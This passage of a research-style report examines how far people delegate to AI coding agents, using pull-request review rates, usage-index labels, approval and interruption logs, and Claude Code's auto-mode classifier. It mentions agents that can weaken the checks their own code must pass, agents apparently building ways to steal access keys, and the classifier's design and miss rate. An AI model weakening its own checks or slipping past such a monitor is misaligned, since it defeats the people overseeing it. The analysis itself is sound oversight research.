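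The mix of agents explains much of the difference. Codex accounts for 77% of the AIDev pull requests in this comparison but only 11% of MOSAIC's. Soualhi and Suleiman report that 90.2% of AIDev's merges without outside review came from Codex. This implies that about 92% of Codex's merged changes had no comment from a second person, compared with about 35% for the other agents. AIDev had lost nearly all of Claude Code's data for these months, so the 35% figure mostly describes Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Chung and Hassan similarly found that 76.5% of Codex's pull requests had no recorded review stage, while 90.3% of Copilot's went through one. They suspect that projects' own rules are partly responsible, because the difference partly reversed when they compared tools within the same 34 repositories.

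A change merged without a second reviewer may still have been checked. A developer who asks Codex for a fix, reads every line of it and merges it is using task assistance, yet Soualhi and Suleiman would count that merge as unreviewed. So the 79% doesn't measure delegation, but it does show that in most cases any check depended on the person who had asked for the change and presumably wanted it finished.

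It's less certain whether agents' work got less scrutiny than people's. Li and colleagues found no review of any kind on 58.2% of agent pull requests and 75.3% of human ones, which suggests that agents' work got more. But they included changes that nobody merged and counted reviews by bots. Soualhi and Suleiman offer a better comparison, based on 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors who couldn't merge changes themselves. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the human submissions and 63.6% of the agents'. The odds of a review were 63.7% lower for an agent, adjusted for the size of the change, its tests and the project's popularity. Odds exaggerate the difference here, since the actual gap was 19 percentage points. Even so, maintainers reviewed most of the ag
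submissions from these outside contributors.

The same study examined riskier changes that altered both an application and the system that tests and releases it. An agent that edits this system can weaken the checks its own code has to pass. These changes made up about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests. The evidence is mixed on whether people reviewed them more closely. In AIDev, 43.1% were merged without outside review, compared with 47.2% of comparable changes to applications alone. In MOSAIC, the share was higher for the risky changes, 56.2% against 42.5%, but with only 80 matched pairs this difference could be chance. For human authors, the share was around 20% for both kinds of change. The agents' unreviewed changes to the testing and release system were typically merged within about half an hour.

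When people did review, they often accepted the work as it was. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which manually inspected 717 closed pull requests with signs of human evaluation, found that 15.4% of the merged ones needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. For Copilot, Chung and Hassan found that about 22% of reviews led to a formal request for changes. Neither figure shows whether reviewers accepted the work because it was good or because their reviews were lax.

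### What a quick merge can show

The median time from opening to merging was 18 minutes for Codex's merged pull requests and nearly four hours for people's. Li and colleagues saw this as a gain in efficiency that also raised doubts about how thorough the reviews were. If a change to a dozen files is merged two minutes after it is opened, almost certainly nobody read it carefully in that time.

But these times are measured from when the pull request opens, and a Codex user could read the finished work before opening one. Copilot opens its pull request before doing the work, which takes a median of about 13 minutes, so its times include a period when there was nothing to review. Quick approval is also sensible for many changes. About a fifth of Codex's pull requests dealt with documentation, where a small fix such as a corrected spelling takes little time to check.

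A slow merge is no better as evidence of control. Reviewed changes to both application and release machinery took a median of 50 hours to merge in AIDev, but most of that time was presumably spent waiting. Chung and Hassan add that a thirty-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review look identical in GitHub's event logs.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same repositories. People may have approved agents' changes too readily, or agents may have made subtler mistakes that careful reviewers missed. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed repair looked almost the same as the rest. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes, but this doesn't prove that it was in charge of maintenance, since a person may have noticed each problem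 and asked for the repair.

Merged changes also take effect at different times. Some projects release each one immediately, while others collect changes for weeks and test them before release, which gives people another chance to reverse a bad change easily. The pull request data don't distinguish between these practices or record what the software does, so a quick merge to a hobby game looks the same as one to a program that handles payments. The data also don't record approvals given during an agent's session.

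### Projects that began after August 2025

Young projects adopted agents fastest from the start. In the February 2026 sample, 26% of the youngest tenth of projects had agent files, against 8% of the oldest. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) applied the same search to 12,794 projects created between the end of August 2025 and early April 2026. They estimated that 71.83 to 76.15% of these projects had adopted agents, compared with 26.46 to 32.89% in a new count of the older projects.

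Agent use within projects had also become much heavier. Among new projects with visible agent files, 41.2% had an agent's mark on more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older projects with such files. Roughly a quarter of all new projects had reached that level, compared with about 3% of all older projects in February.

These new projects are not typical of software. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 5,000 lines and 100 commits within about seven months, which is much easier with an agent. Many are also tools for building or running AI agents, and their developers are unusually keen to use agents. Adoption would probably be slower in an established bank or hospital system. But among people starting a public project by early 2026, using a coding agent had become normal, and the 2025 adoption figures were already badly out of date for this group.

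## How usage indices sort conversations into automation and collaboration

Public code projects record what agents submitted, but seldom what people had asked them to do. Companies that sell AI products can see both, and in 2025 three of them published large studies of how customers used their products. One of these, the Anthropic Economic Index, is the source of the 77% "automation" figure for business use. It divides the use of Claude into *automation*, in which the model completes a task, and *augmentation*, in which person and model work on it together. These labels describe the back-and-forth between person and model, so they don't reliably separate delegation from assistance. A person can check a result very carefully without sending the model another message.

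### From a conversation to a percentage

The method comes from the index's founding paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper analyzed a million conversations from one week of December 2024 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. They came from free and individual paid accounts and excluded business customers. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude read and label the conversations, and worked with the totals.

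Claude first decided whether a conversation might involve an occupational task, and dropped it if not. It then matched each remaining conversation to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what workers in each occupation do. The list is too long for Claude to consider at once, so the researchers arranged the tasks in a tree and Claude chose a branch at each level. The match describes the request, not the person who made it, so somebody planning their own meals can count towards a dietitian's work. Of the conversations that passed the first filter, 23% weren't for work.

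Claude also assigned each conversation to whichever of five modes appeared in it most often, or to none of them.

| Mode | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Asks for a document in a different format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports what happened when they tried the result | Pastes in an error message, tries the fix, pastes in the next error |
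| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the output over several rounds | Gets a draft marketing plan and asks for concrete metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has their own work checked | Asks whether the logic of a database query is right |

Claude was instructed to focus on how the person structured requests and engaged with the AI. The instructions didn't cover what happened after the conversation, which a transcript couldn't show. If a manager requests a draft email and then sends it, the conversation is directive whether or not the manager read the draft first. Of the four questions that separate delegation from assistance, the modes help answer who chose the method but give almost no information about who checked the result or how serious an error would be. Handa and colleagues acknowledge part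 of this limitation, noting that users may edit Claude's answers outside the chat window, so the true share of augmentation could be higher than they measured.

The boundary between automation and collaboration is also sometimes odd. A programmer who pastes in six error messages has run the code and watched it fail six times, yet her conversation counts as automation because the corrections came from the computer rather than her own judgement. Anthropic hasn't kept to this distinction. Its June 2026 edition of the index illustrates the feedback loop, a type of automation, with a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual. By the founding paper's definitions, this looks like task iteration, which is a type of collaboration.

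Handa and colleagues checked 150 of Claude's labels by hand and judged that 90.7% gave the best mode. The labels therefore seem to fit the transcripts fairly well, though the conversations came from users who had sent in feedback and may not be typical. An error rate of about 9% is still large compared with a difference of one or two percentage points between automation and augmentation, unless the errors cancel out.

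### Automation's brief lead in chat

The first sample was 43% automation and 57% augmentation, excluding conversations that fitted no mode. In September 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. Automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time, by 49% to 47%. In the introduction, they described users as "entrusting Claude with more autonomy".

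According to a footnote, however, the researchers replaced the Claude model that labelled the conversations between the March and August samples. When they ran the August conversations through the older model, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. They didn't give the matching figure for augmentation, but if the older model left about 4% of conversations unlabelled, as the newer one did, augmentation would have been about 51%. Automation could have led with 45% only if more than 10% of conversations were unlabelled, and that share never exceeded about 4% in any chat sample that year. So automation almost certainly never took the lead by the older model's labels.

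| Chat sample | Model that did the labelling | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | An earlier Claude model | 41% | 55% |
| March 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 42% | 55% |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 49% | 47% |
| August 2025, relabelled | Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | About 51% (estimate) |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's summary of the series, which dates the first sample to January 2025 and counts unlabelled conversations in the total. When the same model labelled the conversations from both months, automation rose by three points between March and August rather than seven.

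Some of the increase was real, since the older model also found a significant rise in directive conversations, and the rise appeared across a wide range of occupations. It is much less clear whether people handed over more authority. Appel and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident about delegating whole tasks, or that Claude may have improved enough to need fewer corrections. If Claude improved, people need not have given up any authority. Someone who needed three rounds to get a decent cover letter in January and one round in August has moved from augmentation to automation, but may have read the final letter just as closely both times. The coding data fit this explanation. Tasks that involve creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%.

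A change in who uses Claude could also change the automation share. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data in 2026, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, after adjusting for occupation. Women made up only 12% of that sample. If more women started using Claude, the automation share would probably fall even if existing users kept the same habits.

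Comparisons between countries provide some evidence against the idea that people steadily become less cautious and delegate more as they gain experience with Claude. In August, countries with heavier use of Claude per person had less automation, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of task people brought. They found this somewhat counter-intuitive and speculated that culture or unusual habits among each country's early adopters might explain it. Countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle much.

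The growth in directive use also does not establish that managers were delegating business decisions to Claude. Between the first sample and August, business and financial tasks fell from 5.9% of conversations to 3.1%, and management tasks fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Education rose from about 9% to 12%, and the founding paper had already listed geometry homework among the typical directive requests. These are shares of a total that may have been growing quickly, so the number of conversations about business may not have fallen. The chat data also left out companies with business accounts.

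By mid-November 2025, automation had lost its lead. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found 52% augmentation and 45% automation in a sample from that period, with directive conversations down to 32%. The January 2026 report suggests that new features, such as memory across conversations and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It concludes that the underlying trend still favoured automation, but was slower than the August spike had implied.

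The spike may partly have been an artefact of the labelling. For the November sample, the researchers changed the model again, this time to Sonnet 4.5. They describe the effects of such changes as modest, which is fair for most purposes. But a change of model had moved the August figure by four points, as much as automation fell between August and November, and as much as it rose overall from December 2024 to November 2025. The published figures are compatible with a slow drift towards automation in chat, but it would be hard to draw a stronger conclusion from them.

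### What the 77% counts

The September 2025 report was also the first to cover business use through the API. The researchers drew a million records from customers who accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's direct API traffic. They labelled 77% of the records automation and 12% augmentation, and inferred that businesses use Claude to "delegate tasks, rather than as a collaborative tool". About three quarters of the November sample was also automation.

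This is a share of use, not of businesses. At the time, only 9.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The remaining 11% of the API records fitted neither group, almost three times the proportion in chat. This suggests that the five modes, which were designed for conversations, suit API traffic less well, because much of it isn't conversational.

Automation outweighed augmentation in 97% of the kinds of task that appeared in API traffic, compared with 47% in chat. The near-uniformity of the API result is also suspicious, because one would expect more variety if businesses were deciding task by task what they could safely hand over. A simpler explanation is that a request sent by a program needs no back-and-forth, whatever the task.

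A more basic problem with comparing the two percentages is that they count different units. The unit in the chat data is a whole conversation, while in the API data it is one prompt and its response, which may come from the middle of a longer session. According to the January 2026 report, API requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier exchanges.

Suppose a company has 100 sessions with Claude in a day. Fifty are one-exchange jobs, such as "translate this notice". The other fifty are collaborations of ten exchanges each, in which an employee and the model work on a document together. The company therefore produces 50 + 500 = 550 exchanges. If *q* is the fraction of the collaborative exchanges that look like orders when Claude reads them alone, the automation share by exchange is

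(50 + 500*q*) ÷ 550

| How the sessions enter the count | Automated | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for each session | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| One record for each exchange, with its session's label (*q* = 0) | 50 | 550 | 9% |
| One record for each exchange, read alone (*q* = 0.75) | 425 | 550 | 77% |

The employee behaves the same way in every row. "Make the second paragraph shorter" looks like a plain order unless the reader has seen the first nine exchanges, which show that it is part of a collaboration. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real value of *q*, and 0.75 is only the value that reproduces the published figure.

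The 77% could be too high or too low. Software that holds a conversation through the API often resends the earlier messages with each new one. Claude can then recognise the collaboration, and each long session enters the data many times with the correct label. This would push the result towards the 9% in the second row and make automation look rarer than it is by session. Outsiders can't tell the size or direction of the error without knowing how many records included the earlier messages.

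Agents also make usage harder to classify. A coding tool built on the API sends the model a new request after every tool call, so a single bug fix can produce dozens of records. Most contain only test output or file contents, with no human message. The closest of the five modes is probably the feedback loop, which counts as automation. A developer who approved every step by hand could therefore generate fifty records classed as automation in an afternoon.

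Even a perfect count of sessions would not show what happens to Claude's responses. According to the September report, the output "flows directly to end users or downstream systems". This is plausible for many customers, but it describes how the researchers understand programmatic use, and the records can't confirm it because each one ends when Claude answers. About 2% of API use in August involved processing and evaluating business and recruitment data. Suppose two employers each send Claude a CV and ask for a score out of ten. At one, a recruiter reads the CV and then glances at the score as a second opinion. At the other, software rejects everyone who scores below six. Only the second employer has delegated a consequential decision about each applicant, but their API records could be identical.

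The stakes were probably lower for most of the traffic. Computing tasks made up 44% of it, and code often has to pass through tests and a pull request before it takes effect. Marketing and similar writing made up nearly 5%. Office and administrative tasks grew from 10% of API use in August to 13% in November, and the more specific categories included writing personalised sales emails, sorting incoming mail and scheduling meetings. Firms may well send these sales emails with nobody reading them first, which would be delegation by any reasonable definition, though a bad email would mostly just annoy a stranger.

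### Autonomy as a separate rating

To distinguish automation from decision-making, the index's researchers had Claude also rate each transcript in the January 2026 report from 1 to 5 for how much the user had left the AI to decide. Appel and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. It is highly automated because the user gives one instruction and gets one result, but it involves little autonomy because the original text largely determines the answer.

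In November, business use through the API was more automated than chat use, with 64% of API records classed as directive compared with 32% of chat conversations, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. API tasks were also smaller. Claude estimated that a person working alone would need 1.7 hours for the average API task and 3.1 hours for the average chat task. These differences are the best evidence in the index against treating the 77% as a measure of delegated decisions. The businesses had largely decided what they wanted and written it into their software, and Claude produced the result.

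But the comparison has the same weakness as the 77%, because the ratings cover single exchanges. An agent that spends two hundred exchanges on a job may have little discretion in any one of them (open this file, run that test) and still make most of the important choices. Low autonomy per exchange is therefore poor evidence about long agentic work, though it is good evidence about tasks like translation or sorting email. The researchers also describe the ratings as directionally accurate and warn against taking them as exact.

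By June 2026 Anthropic could compare whole sessions in Claude Code with conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. A new classifier identified what each session produced, such as a script, a translation or a website, so the researchers could compare autonomy for the same type of output. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and snippets of code, and averaged 0.37 points across all sessions. About two thirds of the average gap came from people delegating more when producing the same type of output, and the rest came from differences in what they were making.

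Blog posts are the clearest example. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Claude Code sessions ran on Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models. Anthropic takes this to mean that the product probably matters more than the model. The comparison doesn't rule out that people who like to hand work over choose Claude Code in the first place.

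An average gap of 0.37 on a scale from 1 to 5 is modest, though counting Cowork, itself an agent, as chat may have narrowed it. The gap still helps explain the 2025 figures. The chat data showed little change over the year, partly because they excluded Claude Code, where users were delegating the most. Someone who moved their work from chat to Claude Code in the summer of 2025 would have disappeared from the chat index just as they began to delegate more.

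A single prompt doesn't prove that the user was careless, either. If the blogger keeps a guidance file that sets out the audience, tone and structure, one prompt can give more detailed instructions than thirteen rounds of improvised requests. Claude Code also usually saves its output to a file on the user's machine, which the user can rewrite before publishing. The autonomy scale usefully measures who made the choices during the work, but like the older labels, it doesn't cover what the user does with the output afterwards.

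### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises "How People Use ChatGPT", a September 2025 paper by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. Like Anthropic, they used language models to do the classifying so that no researcher saw users' messages, but their categories are different. *Doing* means the user wants an output, such as a draft, a plan or a program. *Asking* is "seeking information or clarification to inform a decision", as National Review quotes the paper. *Expressing* covers the rest, mostly personal reflection and play.

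Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40%, and expressing 11%. Asking was also growing. The sample included only consumer plans. About 30% of use was for work, and programming made up only 4.2% of messages.

OpenAI's categories don't match Anthropic's, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that automation had caught up with augmentation by summer 2025. OpenAI's percentages are shares of messages, while Anthropic's chat figures are shares of conversations. OpenAI would classify a request to shorten a paragraph as "doing", while Anthropic would classify it as augmentation if it came in the middle of a long exchange. The products also attract different users, since coding was the largest use of Claude but a niche activity on ChatGPT.

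Advice is assistance only as long as the person weighs it, but the ChatGPT categories count a message as asking either way. Anthropic's categories obscure this problem. OpenAI treats the popularity of asking as a sign that people value ChatGPT more as an adviser than as something that completes tasks, and it credits the product with "decision support". Asking can hand over more control than assigning a task, even though it sounds safer. A person who has ChatGPT tidy up a letter gives away nothing important, while one who asks whether to accept a job offer, and then does whatever the answer recommends, lets the model settle a major decision. That person keeps what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority but gives up most of the real authority.

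The share of conversations in which people ask an AI to do a task, rather than advise them, is weak evidence of who has control. Researchers would need to know how often people reject the AI's advice, which chat logs seldom record.

### Agents that act in a browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, had data on something closer to delegation in the ordinary sense. In July 2025 it launched Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can fill in forms, send emails and buy things. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied its use up to 22 October. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as a calendar. They excluded web searches because a search collects information without changing anything.

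This is a much stricter test than "directive", because every query counted involved the software acting outside the chat. User approval was also often minimal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that Comet continues on its own once a user starts it, while OpenAI's comparable agent stops for permission before sensitive operations.

What people did with this power was mostly mundane. Yang and colleagues had a model classify all the agentic queries of 100,000 users. Personal use made up 55%, professional use 30% and education 16%. The five most common tasks were:

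| Task | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|
| Help with course exercises | 9% |
| Summarising or analysing research information | 7% |
| Creating or editing documents | 7% |
| Searching for and filtering products | 6% |
| Searching for and filtering research information | 6% |

None of these tasks spends money or commits the user to anything, although a student who has an agent complete graded exercises may be taking a risk. The full list of 90 tasks includes riskier ones, such as buying and selling shares, booking flights and submitting job applications. Shopping for goods was one of the largest categories, at 9% of queries, but it covers everything from looking for discount codes to completing a purchase. A query that ends in a purchase can also count as a search, so it is hard to tell how often the agent paid.

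People who got access to Comet on the first day were 4.3% of its users but made 18.9% of the agentic queries. On average, they each made nine times as many as someone who joined after the general release in October. As with the API records, a count of queries reflects the habits of the heaviest users, so a count of people would probably show agents playing a smaller part in most users' lives.

The study excluded all business and government accounts, so the 30% of use that was professional came from personal accounts. The other providers' data have similar but smaller gaps. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines the tools that agents connect to, notes that the Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity studies cover American platforms and may not reflect use elsewhere, particularly on Chinese platforms. OpenAI's later study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), does include organisations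 and OpenAI's own workers. Those workers have no limits on their AI use and know the models unusually well, and the study warns that they don't represent a typical organisation.

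## How long agents run, who approves their actions and what is at stake

Usage indices classify how people work with a model. Agent product logs also record how long the agent worked before a person typed again, which actions needed approval, when the person interrupted and what the agent did. These records help show who checked the work before it took effect and how serious an error would be. The main study of such logs is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from late 2025 to early 2026.

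The researchers used two sources. In Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions, but nearly all the work was software development. Through the API, they saw agents that thousands of customers had built, but only one tool call at a time.

### Running time

Anthropic timed each turn, which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

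People typically used Claude Code much as they would a chatbot, with a median turn of less than a minute. In the longest turns, some users left an agent alone for most of an hour, nearly twice as long as in the autumn. Almost every percentile below the 99th barely changed, so the growth came from roughly the longest 1% of turns. But long turns account for more of the agent's running time than their number suggests. If 990 turns last 45 seconds each and ten last half an hour, those ten are 1% of the turns and 29% of the running time.

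Individual users may have changed their habits even though the median turn length stayed flat. Claude Code was gaining users quickly, and Anthropic thinks newcomers, who give it less latitude, kept the typical turn short. It suggests that newcomers may also explain why the longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, since the number of users had doubled by mid-February. It also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. The January peak may therefore have been partly seasonal, though the holidays can't explain a rise that began in the autumn.

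Other logs have the same shape. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code's median turn was about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which covers the company's clients in spring 2026, gives one minute and 94 minutes. (One minute is the shortest time its formula can return, so the true median may be lower.)

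Running time is a poor measure of an agent's autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that splits the job among several copies of itself may finish sooner still, so running times can fall even as users delegate more. Waiting can make a run longer without the agent doing more on its own. Jellyfish Research looked into a few of the longest runs and found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Running time also has little to do with the stakes, since an agent can delete a database in two seconds or spend an hour rerunning harmless tests.

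METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compared this estimate with its longest turns and concluded that people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might do the same work in 40 minutes. Anthropic also warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

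### Approvals and interruptions

Permission settings bear more directly on who checks the work. In 2025 Claude Code asked by default before every file edit and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve instead about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

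Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. This approach resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation and depends on users being able to step in. *Claude Code* lets them do so, but browser agents offered only limited ways to intervene, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

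The same figures also fit a more worrying explanation, that experienced users have stopped checking most of what the agent does. They let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the logs don't show whether they were watching. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, it found that users made 32% to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

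The two rates can't settle the matter because they pool sessions with and without auto-approve. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions, and all sessions have the same number of turns. Two very different groups of users would then produce the same overall rate of interruption:

| Invented group of users | Turns interrupted with auto-approve | Turns interrupted without it | Overall |
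|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the agent closely when it runs freely | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Mostly leave it alone when it runs freely | 3% | 13% | 9% |

It is also unclear whether anyone became more trusting. A person had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 between late September and mid-February. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the beginning, and more cautious people may have used the product less. Anthropic adds that some users were changing a default that didn't suit them, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they bring harder tasks. The rates also cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a substantial share of activity as non-interactive, meaning that software starts the agent and there may be nobody to interrupt it.

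Baumann and colleagues found some evidence that users stayed attentive. People interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they objected to the agent's work by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. They objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. However, code from those sessions introduced nearly four times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. The tasks may have differed, so this doesn't prove that review was worse. But a user can complain whenever a button doesn't work and still miss a flaw that only a careful reading of the code would reveal.

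The two studies also differ on how often the agent asks for help. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to share their logs, and the two studies may not count questions in the same way. If the lower figure is typical, users had to notice most problems themselves.

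### How to tell supervision from habit

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that would show whether human approval works: how long people take to approve, how often they edit or refuse a proposal, and how good their reviews are in a checked sample. Evaluators can also insert a wrong proposal among ordinary ones, block it from taking effect and see whether the reviewer notices. If experienced users are supervising actively, they should catch most planted errors, even late in a long session and with auto-approve on. If their review has weakened, they should miss more as the session goes on.

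Anthropic later commissioned a test of step-by-step approval, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

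This strongly suggests that much step-by-step approval was nominal, so experienced users may not have had much more control in the sessions where they kept approving actions by hand than in the others. But the testers' own code wasn't at risk, and they would probably have been more careful if it had been. The experiment also didn't test whether people watching a freely running agent step in at the right moment, and Anthropic's favourable interpretation of the interruption rates depends on that.

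People seem to pay more attention to larger choices. In ordinary use, they approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. The high approval rate is partly to be expected even from careful reviewers, because most permission requests are for routine commands. The 39% rejection rate is harder to explain if people were approving plans out of habit. Even on larger choices, an attentive person may follow the agent's lead. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent that leaned at random towards one of two defensible options, and the analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time.

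The volume of work also limits how much anyone can review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few companies used agents so heavily in 2025, but people whose agents produce this much have to choose what to check.

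### What the actions put at stake

To estimate the stakes, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its API traffic and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The risk scale ran from calls where an error would have no consequences to calls where it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from agents that appeared to be following explicit instructions to agents that appeared to be operating independently. The researchers set no fixed criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgement. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

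| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as exact measurements. Independent cryptocurrency trading, for instance, got an oddly low risk score of 2.2. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Anthropic couldn't tell whether any trade went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The highest scores may therefore overstate the danger of agents' real work. But the researchers left out any group with too few calls or customers, so a single bank's unusual and risky agent would not appear.

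Most of the main results were reassuring. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Software's share of jobs was probably smaller, because jobs with many steps contribute more calls and coding jobs tend to have many steps.

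The 73% is probably too high as a measure of oversight. When the researchers checked Claude's labels, the "no human involvement" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. For example, an agent that moderates a forum handles messages from people who aren't supervising it. Some customers may have had staff review the results later, outside Anthropic's view, which would make the true figure higher. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where the agent usually has more choices to make.

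Although 0.8% sounds negligible, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample alone. It is also a share of calls, and most calls in a job only prepare for the one that matters. If a job takes *n* calls, the average number of irreversible actions per job is

0.008 × *n*

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a job of ten calls averages 0.08 irreversible actions, so at most about one job in twelve includes one. At 125 calls, the average is one per job. An agent that looks up 124 records and then emails a customer would produce the same 0.8% rate, even though every job includes an irreversible action. Anthropic couldn't group calls into jobs, so the data don't show which case is closer to the truth.

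Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but sending one by mistake does little harm. Engineers can roll back a faulty release to an online shop in minutes, but by then the shop may have paid out a thousand wrong refunds.

*How are AI agents used?* classified published tools instead of tool calls and used downloads to estimate how much people used them. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools were for occupations whose decisions have a medium impact by O\*NET's ranking, although tools for financial transactions were growing fast. This is good evidence that agents were gaining the means to act. It's weaker evidence about stakes, because much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control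 a web browser, which can be used for anything from scrolling a page to transferring someone's savings. A download also doesn't prove that an agent used the tool.

### When automatic approval became the default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in *auto mode* from 14 August. In auto mode, a second model called a *classifier* takes over most approvals from the user, allowing or blocking the actions the agent proposes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project don't need the classifier's approval. For riskier actions, such as shell commands, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach or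 asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Cursor made a similar change in 2026. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier reviews only a small share of actions and blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted in about 7% of chats.

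Anthropic mainly argued that people were poor at catching dangerous commands. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. The remaining 110 got past both. In his response, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people down, but points to the 11% that the classifier missed and asks for more outside confirmation.

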